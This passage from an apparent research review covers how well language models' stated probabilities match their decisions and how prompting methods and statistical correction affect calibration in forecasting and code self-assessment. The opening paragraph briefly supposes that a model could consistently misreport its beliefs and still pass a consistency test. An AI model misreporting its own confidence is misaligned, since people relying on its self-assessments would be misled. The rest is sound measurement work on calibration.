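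Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with a flat or weak relationship, and in the last, Llama on the fever task, choices moved in the wrong direction. A model that passes both tests behaves like some nearly rational decision-maker who believes the stated numbers, but a model that misreported its beliefs in a consistent way could also pass. Passing also didn't guarantee that a model's probabilities obeyed the law of total probability.

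Barkan and colleagues found a closer match between stated probabilities and decisions. Models accepted contracts when their stated chance of success exceeded a threshold and declined them otherwise, with few exceptions. But the model wrote its decision immediately after the probability, in the same reply, so it could make one fit the other. Yamin and colleagues' test was stricter because it used separate sessions. Together, the results suggest that a strong model's stated probability is a useful but incomplete guide to what it will do, and that a model that states overconfident probabilities is likely to act overconfidently too.

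### Do the results agree with those for forecasts?

Researchers have tested only a few steps on both forecasts and self-assessments, and the results only partly agree. Asking for a range before a probability slightly improved forecasts in Lu's experiment, and ranges helped Gemini identify its wrong answers. Reasoning first may have slightly improved the 2024 models' forecasts, but it made no difference to GPT-5's self-assessments and worsened Gemini's.

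Arguing against a judgment seems to help more with finished work than with forecasts. The premortem prompt, which had models explain both outcomes, improved the Brier score by 0.008, which was not statistically significant. Searching for bugs improved it by 0.09 to 0.14 compared with ordinary review, plausibly because a bug is already in the code, while a model forecasting without news has no new evidence to examine. The models were also far more overconfident when reviewing code, which left more room for improvement.

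Past outcomes can correct calibration in both settings, much as they can widen intervals that are too narrow. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical correction reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error after ordinary review from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Such a correction doesn't change how the solutions are ranked, so it doesn't help identify which ones are broken.

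The forecasting prompts that asked for a base rate have no exact counterpart in self-assessment, but a developer could easily measure a model's success rate on earlier tasks and put it in the prompt. If GPT-5.2-Codex had given its actual success rate of 35% for every task, its Brier score would have been 0.23, better than with any of the three ways of asking. None of these studies tested whether a model given its success rate would use it as a starting point or simply repeat it.
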